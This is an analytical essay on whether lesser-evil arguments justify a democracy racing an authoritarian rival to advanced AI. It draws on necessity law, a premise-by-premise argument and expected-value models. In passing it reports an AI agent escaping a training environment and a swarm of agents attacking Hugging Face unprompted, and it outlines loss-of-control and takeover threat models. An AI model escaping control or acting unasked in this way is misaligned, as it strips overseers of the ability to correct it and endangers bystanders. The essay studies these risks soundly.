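# Lesser-evil arguments for democracies racing authoritarian rivals to advanced AI

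## Lesser-evil reasoning and the contest over advanced AI

Some AI developers, officials and writers hold that a democracy should build very powerful artificial intelligence, despite the danger, because an authoritarian state might otherwise build it first, which they think would be much worse. People who make this lesser-evil argument usually conclude that the democracy should hurry. The democracy is nearly always the United States and the rival is China, but the argument would apply to any democracy facing an authoritarian state with the means to compete. Philosophers and judges were working on arguments of this general form long before there were computers.

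### Destroying a house to save a town

On 24 December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, the city's alcalde (chief magistrate), John Geary, blew up a house and store with gunpowder to stop the flames. The owners had been carrying out their goods and could have saved more of them, perhaps all, if Geary had waited. They sued him for $65,000 and won $7,500. The Supreme Court of California reversed that award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). Blowing up someone's house is normally a serious wrong, but the court held that a person who does it in good faith, under apparent necessity, to save nearby buildings does not have to pay for it.

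A lesser-evil justification is the claim that a normally wrong or dangerous act is permissible because it prevents something much worse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Helen Frowe and Jonathan Parry write that a person's right against harm is weighty but not absolute, and that others may infringe it when that is necessary to achieve a sufficiently important good. Most philosophers who accept such justifications think they often permit an act without requiring it. The claim that a democracy *must* race is therefore stronger than the claim that it may.

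The law attaches sensible conditions to this sort of defence, and they are worth applying to the AI race. The Californian judges insisted that the necessity "must be clearly shown", and remarked that an owner's judgment about his own house is clouded by interest. Interest also clouds the judgment of anyone who stands to profit from the gunpowder. The legal scholar Thomas Morawetz, in *Justification*, adds that the act must be the least harmful option the agent knows of, and that people who negligently create the emergency are not fully excused. For example, a driver who knowingly takes out a car with bad brakes, then swerves into a shop window to miss a pedestrian, remains liable for the recklessness.

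Sailors who throw passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat can never be sure that a rescue ship is not about to appear. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* section requires that the threatened harm be imminent. Its commentary addresses the uncertainty in such cases, arguing that a high probability of disaster has to be enough because nobody could ever meet a demand for certainty. This matters for AI because the dangers of building it and of not building it are both uncertain, and people disagree sharply about how likely each one is.

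### Why it is neither self-defence nor a net gain

Lesser-evil justifications differ from self-defence, although a race against a hostile state is easily described as self-defence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of self-defence, an attacker is trying to kill a victim, who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The victim may throw it, and the attacker has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no right to fight back, because in those circumstances he has no right not to be killed. Philosophers call him liable to the harm. The San Francisco householders had attacked nobody and kept their rights throughout, which is why many people feel that somebody ought to have compensated them, despite the court's ruling. Some philosophers also think that the victims of a lesser-evil act may forcibly resist it, though this is disputed.

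A regime that plans to dominate its neighbours may be morally liable to lose the chance to do so. But an AI system that escapes its developers' control would also endanger bystanders: the democracy's own citizens, the people living under the rival regime, and billions of others who have no part in the contest. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a defender who will kill a bystander as a side effect needs a lesser-evil justification, and that the death must be substantially less bad than the harm the defender prevents. Killing one bystander to save one victim does not meet this standard. So even if the race counts as self-defence, the risk it imposes on bystanders still needs a lesser-evil justification.

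The other confusion is with ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, which approves an act whenever the gains exceed the losses, by however little. Killing one person to save two comes out one life ahead. Defenders of lesser-evil justifications mostly reject that sum. Because the person harmed still has a right, they require what Frowe and Parry call a "substantial disparity" between the harm done and the good achieved. Suppose, purely for illustration, that racing carried a 10% chance of catastrophe and holding back carried an 11% chance of an equally bad one. A cost-benefit analyst would race. Someone relying on a lesser-evil justification would have a hard time explaining why one percentage point is enough. (A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would side with the analyst and see no need for the extra margin.)

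A third plea, "We had no choice," can sound similar, but it is a claim of duress. Lawyers treat duress as an excuse, meaning that the act was regrettable but the pressure was more than a reasonably firm person could resist. Someone who pleads necessity claims to have done the right thing. Morawetz points out that people who help with a justified act share in the justification, while an excuse covers only the person under pressure. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. That is closer to duress than to a lesser-evil argument, which might matter to an engineer deciding whether to join in.

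### What advanced AI is, and why its builders fear it

Here, advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at most cognitive work. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing, and AI that far exceeds the best humans is usually called superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, gives a more concrete picture in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments. Its owner can run millions of copies at once, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in January 2026 he thought it might be only one or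 two years away, or considerably further. In another 2026 essay, he observed that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The builders worry most about alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that an automated training process sets a modern system's hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and the system's behaviour emerges from them. Alignment is hard because engineers do not write that behaviour themselves, so they have no faulty line of code to fix when something goes wrong. If alignment fails, the result could be loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can any longer correct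 or stop them. This could happen without any malice. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal may have reason to acquire them and to keep people from interfering.

Alignment alone would not make the technology safe, because someone could order an obedient system to do harm. People could misuse such a system to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They could also use it to take power or to keep it permanently. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who might refuse orders, but a ruler with enough obedient machines would no longer need them. The result could be lock-in, where a regime or a set of values becomes very hard to change. Gizmodo reported a similar list of worries from Amodei: "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power".

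The racing argument depends heavily on which of these dangers is largest. Who owns the system matters far more if the fear is a dictator with an obedient machine army than if it is a machine that obeys nobody.

The people building these systems say much of this openly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps how serious the stakes are (quoted in Axios). In November his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also reports their account of how OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent got out of a closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause put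 it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Why a state would want it first

Amodei asks readers to imagine a national security adviser who learns of a new country with 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman. The country takes ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. The adviser would be alarmed if it were a foreign power, and would probably wish it were on his own side.

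The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the reasoning behind that wish in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In this argument, AI automates most labour, including research, so its owner's economy and technology pull ahead of everyone else's, which then leads to military superiority. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small head start could grow into a very large one. The result would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological or other superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Whether the first state to build advanced AI would gain such an advantage is contested, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves have doubts.

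A state might also want to be first for less dramatic reasons. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the example of the company's own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. *2028* argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model before any American one, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants the US government to hold back. Still, the example is a good one because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or world domination. Any intelligence service would value a few months' exclusive access to such a tool.

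### The contest as of December 2026

American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable models and lead Chinese companies by some months. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, name Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among those catching up, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three leading American ones. America's lead rests heavily on compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the processing power they supply. American firms design the best of these chips, and the US government restricts their export to China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce only 4% as much total processing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. By late November, Ahmed (2026),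 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was reporting that these controls had put Chinese developers under pressure and that the gap might reach nine months.

A country can be ahead in this contest without racing. Racing means setting the pace of AI development mainly to reach advanced AI before a rival. A company that moves fast only because customers pay for better models is not racing, although it may look the same from outside. Restraint means developing more slowly than one could, or stopping, for the sake of safety. One form of restraint is pacing, in which developers slow capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits of this kind, which would require AI companies to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

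Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. The company expects an unending contest for advantage. That may well be right, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to take risks now and be careful after victory, because it is hard to say when the careful period would begin.

### The question

Building advanced AI is dangerous. The question is whether a democracy may still build it as fast as it needs to in order to beat an authoritarian rival, on the grounds that the rival getting there first would be much worse.

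Someone who thinks that AI is safe, or that its benefits outweigh its risks, doesn't need a lesser-evil argument to justify building it. One way to tell the two kinds of justification apart is to imagine that the rival no longer exists. The case from benefits would survive. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman speak of scientific discovery, new businesses and treatments for diseases, all of which would be just as welcome without a rival. The lesser-evil justification would disappear, but the danger its defenders had conceded would remain. Many people who favour racing hold both views, which is consistent but can make it hard to tell which one their support depends on.

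Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interests from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. On a cosmopolitan view, the moral claim holds only if that nation's winning would be much better for the world. A lesser-evil justification has to defend the moral claim, because an AI catastrophe would harm people everywhere, and their rights do not depend on which country they live in.

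The San Francisco fire is an imperfect guide to the AI race. The house that Geary blew up would have burned within minutes anyway, so its owners lost only the goods they might still have carried out. His gunpowder would not have burned down the city by itself, whereas an advanced AI that escaped control could do at least as much damage as the thing it was supposed to prevent. The owners also survived to sue him, but after the worst outcomes that AI developers describe, there might be nobody left to compensate.

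The requirement to show necessity applies fully to racing, as it did to Geary's destruction of the house. A democracy with a lead might be able to use some of it to work on safety, limit the rival's supply of chips, or seek an agreement under which both sides slow down. If one of these would keep the rival from winning at less risk to everyone, racing is not the lesser evil, even if the rival's victory would be terrible.

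## The argument for racing, premise by premise

Advocates of racing rarely set out the whole argument. At a golf tournament in Ireland in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A good deal has to be true before that justifies building something dangerous. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

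1. Developers can build advanced AI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage.
3. An authoritarian rival will build it if the democracy holds back.
4. The rival's control of it would be much worse than the democracy's.
5. The democracy can prevent that by building it first.
6. The risk that the democracy adds by building it is smaller than the harm it averts.

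If all six premises hold, the democracy is permitted to build advanced AI as fast as it must to be first. Most advocates go further and think it should.

Four of these premises are factual, so evidence could in principle change someone's mind about them. They concern when developers can build advanced AI, what its first owner would gain, what the rival would do, and whether getting there first would stop the rival. Premises 4 and 6 mix fact with morality. How a regime would use advanced AI is a prediction, but how much worse that would be than a democracy's use of it is partly a moral judgment. Engineers might estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system, but they can't calculate how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting to avoid a permanent dictatorship.

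Because the argument needs every premise, modest doubts about each one add up. Suppose someone gives each of the first five premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then about 33%, so racing would avert something much worse in only about a third of cases. The danger from racing doesn't shrink by the same proportion, because it depends on which premise is false. A democracy that raced would mostly have wasted money if advanced AI was fifty years off, but if the rival was never going to build it, the democracy would have created the danger alone, without preventing anything worse.

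Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four main assumptions behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or probably will. Their list does not include the premises that racing works and that its added risk is worth taking. A lesser-evil argument needs both, since it starts from the view that building AI is dangerous.

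### The prize for getting there first

In May 2026 Anthropic expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028. In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (Amodei, 2026). If advanced AI were decades away, a democracy could safely hold back for a while to see what its rival did, but with only a year or two left, waiting is itself risky.

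Advocates disagree about how much the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake," a line that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote as the essence of the racing view. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, thinks the loser might never catch up. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could close the gap by building more, but Brose thinks AI's ability to speed up AI research would make that kind of catching up impossible. Brose has a financial interest in the race because his company sells autonomous weapons systems, though that doesn't make him wrong about the feedback loop. The columnist Marc Thiessen uses Brose's reasoning to argue against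 any slowdown in *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026).

Anthropic does not expect the race to have a finish line, but it thinks a lead in AI would spread into other fields because AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. It also thinks a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. This more modest premise is easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's, but it gives less support to the case for racing. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, losing is far less frightening if the winner cannot dominate everyone else and the losers may catch up.

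The argument for racing also depends on what the lead is in. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) imagines the United States owning the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In his view, the gap that matters is one that changes what one side can do to the other, which a higher place on a leaderboard may not do. One example would be the ability to launch cyberattacks that American defenders can neither detect nor recover from.

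Anthropic partly anticipates this. It divides the competition into four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how widely its own economy and government use them, how many other countries run on its technology, and whether its politics can withstand the economic upheaval. It considers model capability the most important, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. That seems right to me about how technologies usually matter, but it is awkward for the racing argument, because a democracy could take all the risks of building advanced AI first and still lose.

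### What the rival would do

Amodei's case for building AI rests partly on the threat of authoritarian rivals. In his September essay, he wrote that not building it deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a January passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that China is second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. Anthropic adds that no country besides China has well-funded, highly talented laboratories chasing the American ones, and that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

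All this shows that China is trying hard while the United States is ahead, but the premise is about what China would do if the United States held back. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese developers of keeping up partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, and of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies to collect those outputs. If this is true, an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. They would presumably carry on, but perhaps more slowly than advocates of racing assume.

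### Two dangers in a Chinese lead

Bauschard quotes in full the passage on China in Amodei's September essay. In it, Amodei agrees with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and he gives two reasons. The first is that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second is that even if those projects avoided such risks, China could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)".

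The two reasons need different evidence. Military domination requires AI that obeys the Chinese government, whereas the alignment worry depends on Chinese developers being less careful than American ones. Anthropic offers some figures on safety testing to show that they are less careful. But the phrase "carefully preventing" in Amodei's essay is hard to reconcile with one of his reasons for writing it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

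Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but treats the same systems as obedient tools of a state when he discusses China. This criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions China's alignment risks before its drones. Still, anyone who thinks loss of control is likely should give less weight to the threat from China's drones.

Anthropic also fears repression inside China and in the countries that buy its technology. It cites Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. More capable AI would make such a system cheaper and more pervasive.

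The premise requires the rival's control to be worse than the democracy's, not just terrible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say someone might prefer an American victory because liberal democracies are substantially less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. This comparison leaves out the companies that would run the systems. In January, Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He then ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say (Axios).

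### What being first would prevent

Anthropic's May paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, China puts them to use faster, and its hackers have gained deeper access to foreign infrastructure. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing.

So even in the good scenario, the Chinese government gets very powerful AI a year or two late. The delay could be very valuable for some purposes. Anthropic hopes that democracies would use the time to write the rules for AI, secure their networks, attract allies and bargain with Beijing from strength. It also expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. But being first does much less to prevent repression inside China than to prevent China from dominating other countries, because the regime could still automate its police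 later, for example in 2030 instead of 2028.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes a more ambitious use of the time gained. A coalition of democracies would secure a clear advantage in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined its side. Sam Altman also made a case for democratic AI in 2024. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, both men hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. That hope also depends on a prediction about politics, that the winners will use their advantage well and quickly.

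### Whether the added risk is smaller

Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that he ranked this risk above safety and job losses. This is the plainest form of the sixth premise, though Bessent did not estimate the risks he compared.

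Trump's argument barely depends on the premise, because he mostly denies that AI is dangerous. He told the reporters in Ireland that critics of AI were raising "things that won't happen", and said later that day that AI would do more good than bad, "but by a lot" (AsiaOne). This argument rests on AI's benefits and would apply even without a rival. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, came closer to a lesser-evil argument when he called for safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", while insisting that losing America's edge would threaten national security.

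A better argument for the premise is that slowing down adds little safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the reasoning, though they do not accept it. Researchers learn how to align powerful systems by studying them, and may eventually get those systems to do much of the research. Slowing AI therefore slows alignment work too, so a democracy that races gives up less safety than it seems to.

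Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when slowing down to work on alignment would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. If he is right on both points, a democracy that refuses to slow down is adding a large risk, and the sixth premise becomes much harder to defend.

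### For the nation or for the world

Many official statements about racing are about the national interest. The US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Anthropic, by contrast, says it is concerned about risks to humanity from any powerful authoritarian system that has frontier AI.

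Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the national-interest version as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The payoffs below show only how each nation ranks the outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Nation holds back** | 3 for each | 0 for the nation, 4 for the rival |
| **Nation races** | 4 for the nation, 0 for the rival | 2 for each |

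If the rival races, the nation gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the nation gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the nation whatever the rival does, although both nations would prefer the 3 they each get when neither races to the 2 they each get when both do.

A lesser-evil argument does not apply in the left-hand column, where the rival holds back. A nation that races in that case prevents no greater evil, and it imposes the danger on everyone else to get 4 instead of 3. The premise about what the rival would do therefore matters much more to the moral version of the argument than to the selfish one.

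### How fast a democracy may go

The boldest conclusion is that the democracy should not slow down at all. Brose wants developers to be as careful as humanly possible, "but we cannot slow down" (Thiessen). *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026) reported Trump's argument that China would gain the most from a slowdown and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

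Anthropic instead wants what it calls a "safe, near-term lead", a position someone could accept while still rejecting racing. It recommends stopping China from getting American chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, cracking down on distillation, and promoting American AI abroad. The first two measures lengthen the lead by slowing China down, without requiring American companies to go faster. Anthropic also considers a close race dangerous in itself, because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

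In January Amodei considered a slowdown impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, but by September he was asking American companies to slow down (Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But according to Bauschard, Amodei said democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

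Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous capability in January 2028 and Chinese companies in October. The Americans could spend up to nine months on safety and still get there no later than the Chinese. But using all nine would produce the close race Anthropic wants to avoid, so they could use only part of the lead. This helps explain why Amodei wants to slow AI and tighten chip controls at the same time. The extra year or two he wants for alignment is about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes to secure, and longer than the lead American companies have now.

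His latest statement still cites authoritarian rivals but relies on them less. Amodei (2026) wrote on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever lost that last belief, he added, it would stop. On this view, fear of China would not justify building AI that Anthropic thought it could not make safe. He also denied that his "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

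In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the AI companies, responds to worries about China by agreeing with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This position is far from the claim that every month counts.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends a still weaker conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined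 to build superintelligence regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Lifland's plan allows the lesser-evil argument, but requires the United States to find out whether the rival would go ahead before relying on the premise that it would.

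## How much worse the rival must be for racing to be the lesser evil

Racing makes the democracy more likely to get advanced AI first, but it probably also makes the AI more dangerous, because the people building it have less time for safety work. Whether racing is worth the added danger depends on how bad the rival's victory would be, and simple arithmetic shows how bad it has to be.

The arithmetic needs four quantities:

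- *w* is the chance that the democracy gets there first. Otherwise the rival does.
- *d* is the chance that the democracy's AI ends in catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control, if the democracy is first.
- *a* is the chance that the authoritarian rival's AI ends in catastrophe, if the rival is first.
- *V* is the value of a future in which the rival controls advanced AI without catastrophe, on a scale where control by the democracy is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0.

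The expected value of a policy is then:

*w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)*V*

The first term covers futures in which the democracy wins without a catastrophe, the second covers futures in which the rival does, and futures that end in catastrophe count as zero.

*V* is the hardest of the four to think about. It depends on how someone would choose between certain control by the rival and a gamble that ends in either democratic control or catastrophe. Someone who would take the gamble only if the chance of catastrophe was below 20% has a *V* of 0.8, and someone who would accept a chance of up to 50% has a *V* of 0.5. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction has a *V* below zero.

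### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Racing raises the democracy's chance of building advanced AI first from 50% under restraint to 90%, but it also makes both sides' AI more dangerous.

| | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| *d* | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *a* | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Democracy wins, no catastrophe | 63% | 45% |
| Rival wins, no catastrophe | 6% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 31% | 15% |

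Racing is worth 0.63 + 0.06*V* and restraint is worth 0.45 + 0.40*V*. Racing is therefore better only if *V* is below about 0.53.

The bottom half of the table shows where that threshold comes from. Racing cuts the chance of living under the rival by 34 percentage points, of which 18 go to democratic control and 16 to catastrophe. So racing replaces life under the rival with a slightly better than even chance of democratic control and catastrophe otherwise. That trade is worthwhile only for someone who thinks life under the rival would be about half as good as life under the democracy, or worse.

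A lesser-evil justification requires racing to be substantially better than restraint, so *V* would have to be well below the 0.53 threshold. At a *V* of 0.5, racing is worth only slightly more than restraint, 0.66 compared with 0.65.

Suppose racing is safer, so that *d* is 0.2 instead of 0.3. Racing is then worth 0.72 + 0.06*V*, and the threshold rises to about 0.79. Someone who thinks the rival's control would be three-quarters as good as the democracy's should now race, whereas they should hold back if *d* is 0.3. If *d* is 0.5, racing is the worse choice at any *V* above zero. Two people who agree on how bad the rival's control would be can therefore disagree about whether to race because they estimate the technical risk differently.

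### Why the argument needs a middling level of risk

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If the book is right, *d* and *a* are both 1, *V* drops out of the calculation, and every policy under which somebody builds superintelligence is worth nothing, no matter who builds it.

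At the other extreme, control is easy and *d* and *a* are both zero. Racing is then the better choice at any *V* below 1, but it does so little harm that it hardly needs a lesser-evil argument.

Between the extremes, the same amount of added risk matters more when the risk is already high. Using the chances of being first from the worked example, we can suppose that racing adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe whoever wins. If racing raises that chance from zero to 10%, it is the better policy whenever *V* is below about 0.76. If racing raises it from 80% to 90%, it halves humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it isn't the better policy at any *V* above zero. The lesser-evil argument is strongest when the danger is large enough that racing needs a justification but small enough that winning is still worth a lot.

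Economists have found a similar pattern in models of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that lose all future profits if disaster strikes, which becomes more likely as their technology gets further ahead of safety. An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by changing course alone. When the hazard is low, only racing by both firms is stable; at middling levels, both racing and pacing are stable; and when the hazard is high, only pacing is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China.

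Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states and find that a pause serves both states' interests once losing control would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. The model describes what selfish players would do, and they may race when they have no right to. Still, if even selfish players would stop at high levels of risk, it is hard to see how a moral argument could support continuing to race.

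### How much danger racing adds

The worked example assumes that restraint cuts the democracy's chance of being first from 90% to 50%. If the democracy could slow down and still keep its 90% chance, restraint would be worth 0.81 + 0.08*V*, which beats racing unless the rival's rule would be worse than catastrophe. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how much a democracy can improve safety before it loses its lead.

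The rival may have to be quite a lot worse. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives example figures for the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to beating top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance might fall to about 40% "while staying ahead of China". That is still appalling: with three leading companies, it works out at roughly 1% per company per month, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But if a democracy can cut the risk by 35 percentage points and stay ahead, the threat from its rival doesn't justify refusing to do so.

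The economist Li Gan used some of these figures to build a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, because about four-fifths of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries spreading, and that share shrinks as the gap closes. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, and the follower only draws level as the pause ends.

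Some kinds of restraint backfire in the same model. Capping the leader's monthly risk slows the leader late in the process, when its AI is already very capable, and lets the follower catch up with AI that is equally capable but less safe. This raises the chance of catastrophe to 97%. The low figure for a pause depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the follower's project stays dangerous until it finishes too.

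Semafor summarised Amodei's advice to democracies as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Responding to Amodei's January 2026 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that a small lead would allow much care. He put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. If things went well for Anthropic and it led by three months, he thought the chance would still be perhaps 20%. He expected it to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, used well for safety, but he gave no figure and thought such a lead unlikely.

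A lead reduces risk only if the democracy spends it well. A democracy that races to get a long lead and then races to keep it gets none of that reduction. Even a democracy willing to spend its lead may gain less than it hoped. Greenblatt pointed out that once AI automates AI research, progress might be so fast that using a fifth or a tenth of the compute would gain only a little calendar time.

### A simulation that favoured racing

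The blogger niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, tried to settle the question with a Monte Carlo model, which gives each uncertain input a range of possible values, draws from those ranges many thousands of times, and looks at the spread of results. Extinction was worth 0, and a future in which an international consortium built transformative AI without time pressure was worth 1. The other main assumptions, on average, were these:

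| | Chance of extinction | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| US stays out and China builds it | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

In niplav's model, if the United States stayed out, China was certain to reach advanced AI first, though about four years later than in a race. Racing scored 0.754 on average and not racing 0.722. niplav had expected not racing to score higher.

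Racing is the better choice in the model even though Chinese control is assigned more than four-fifths of the value of American control. Racing adds almost no danger, so even a mild preference for an American victory is enough to favour it. The published averages imply that the United States wins only slightly more than half of the simulated races, which makes the overall chance of extinction about 15% whether it races or not.

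Opponents of racing reject that assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for instance, argue that racing would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. The assumption wasn't quite niplav's own view either. The 10% figure was meant to suit a typical reader, while niplav put the chance of doom at about 60%, mostly from scenarios with a race, and at about 45% without one. Changing only those two figures in the model gives roughly 0.35 for racing and 0.47 for not racing, which reverses the result. The assumption that China would certainly win if America stayed out is also doubtful, since China might slow down too.

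In the model, niplav also compared racing with campaigning for the international consortium. A campaign with a 10% chance of success was worth 0.748, slightly less than racing. At 20% it was worth 0.774, so niplav concluded that campaigning was better if it had at least a 20% chance. Those were the only two values niplav reported, and linear interpolation between them puts the break-even chance at about 13%. In the simulation, China builds the technology alone if the campaign fails. A democracy that could go back to racing after a refusal might reasonably try for an agreement even if the chance of success were lower.

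### Whether the numbers are worth having

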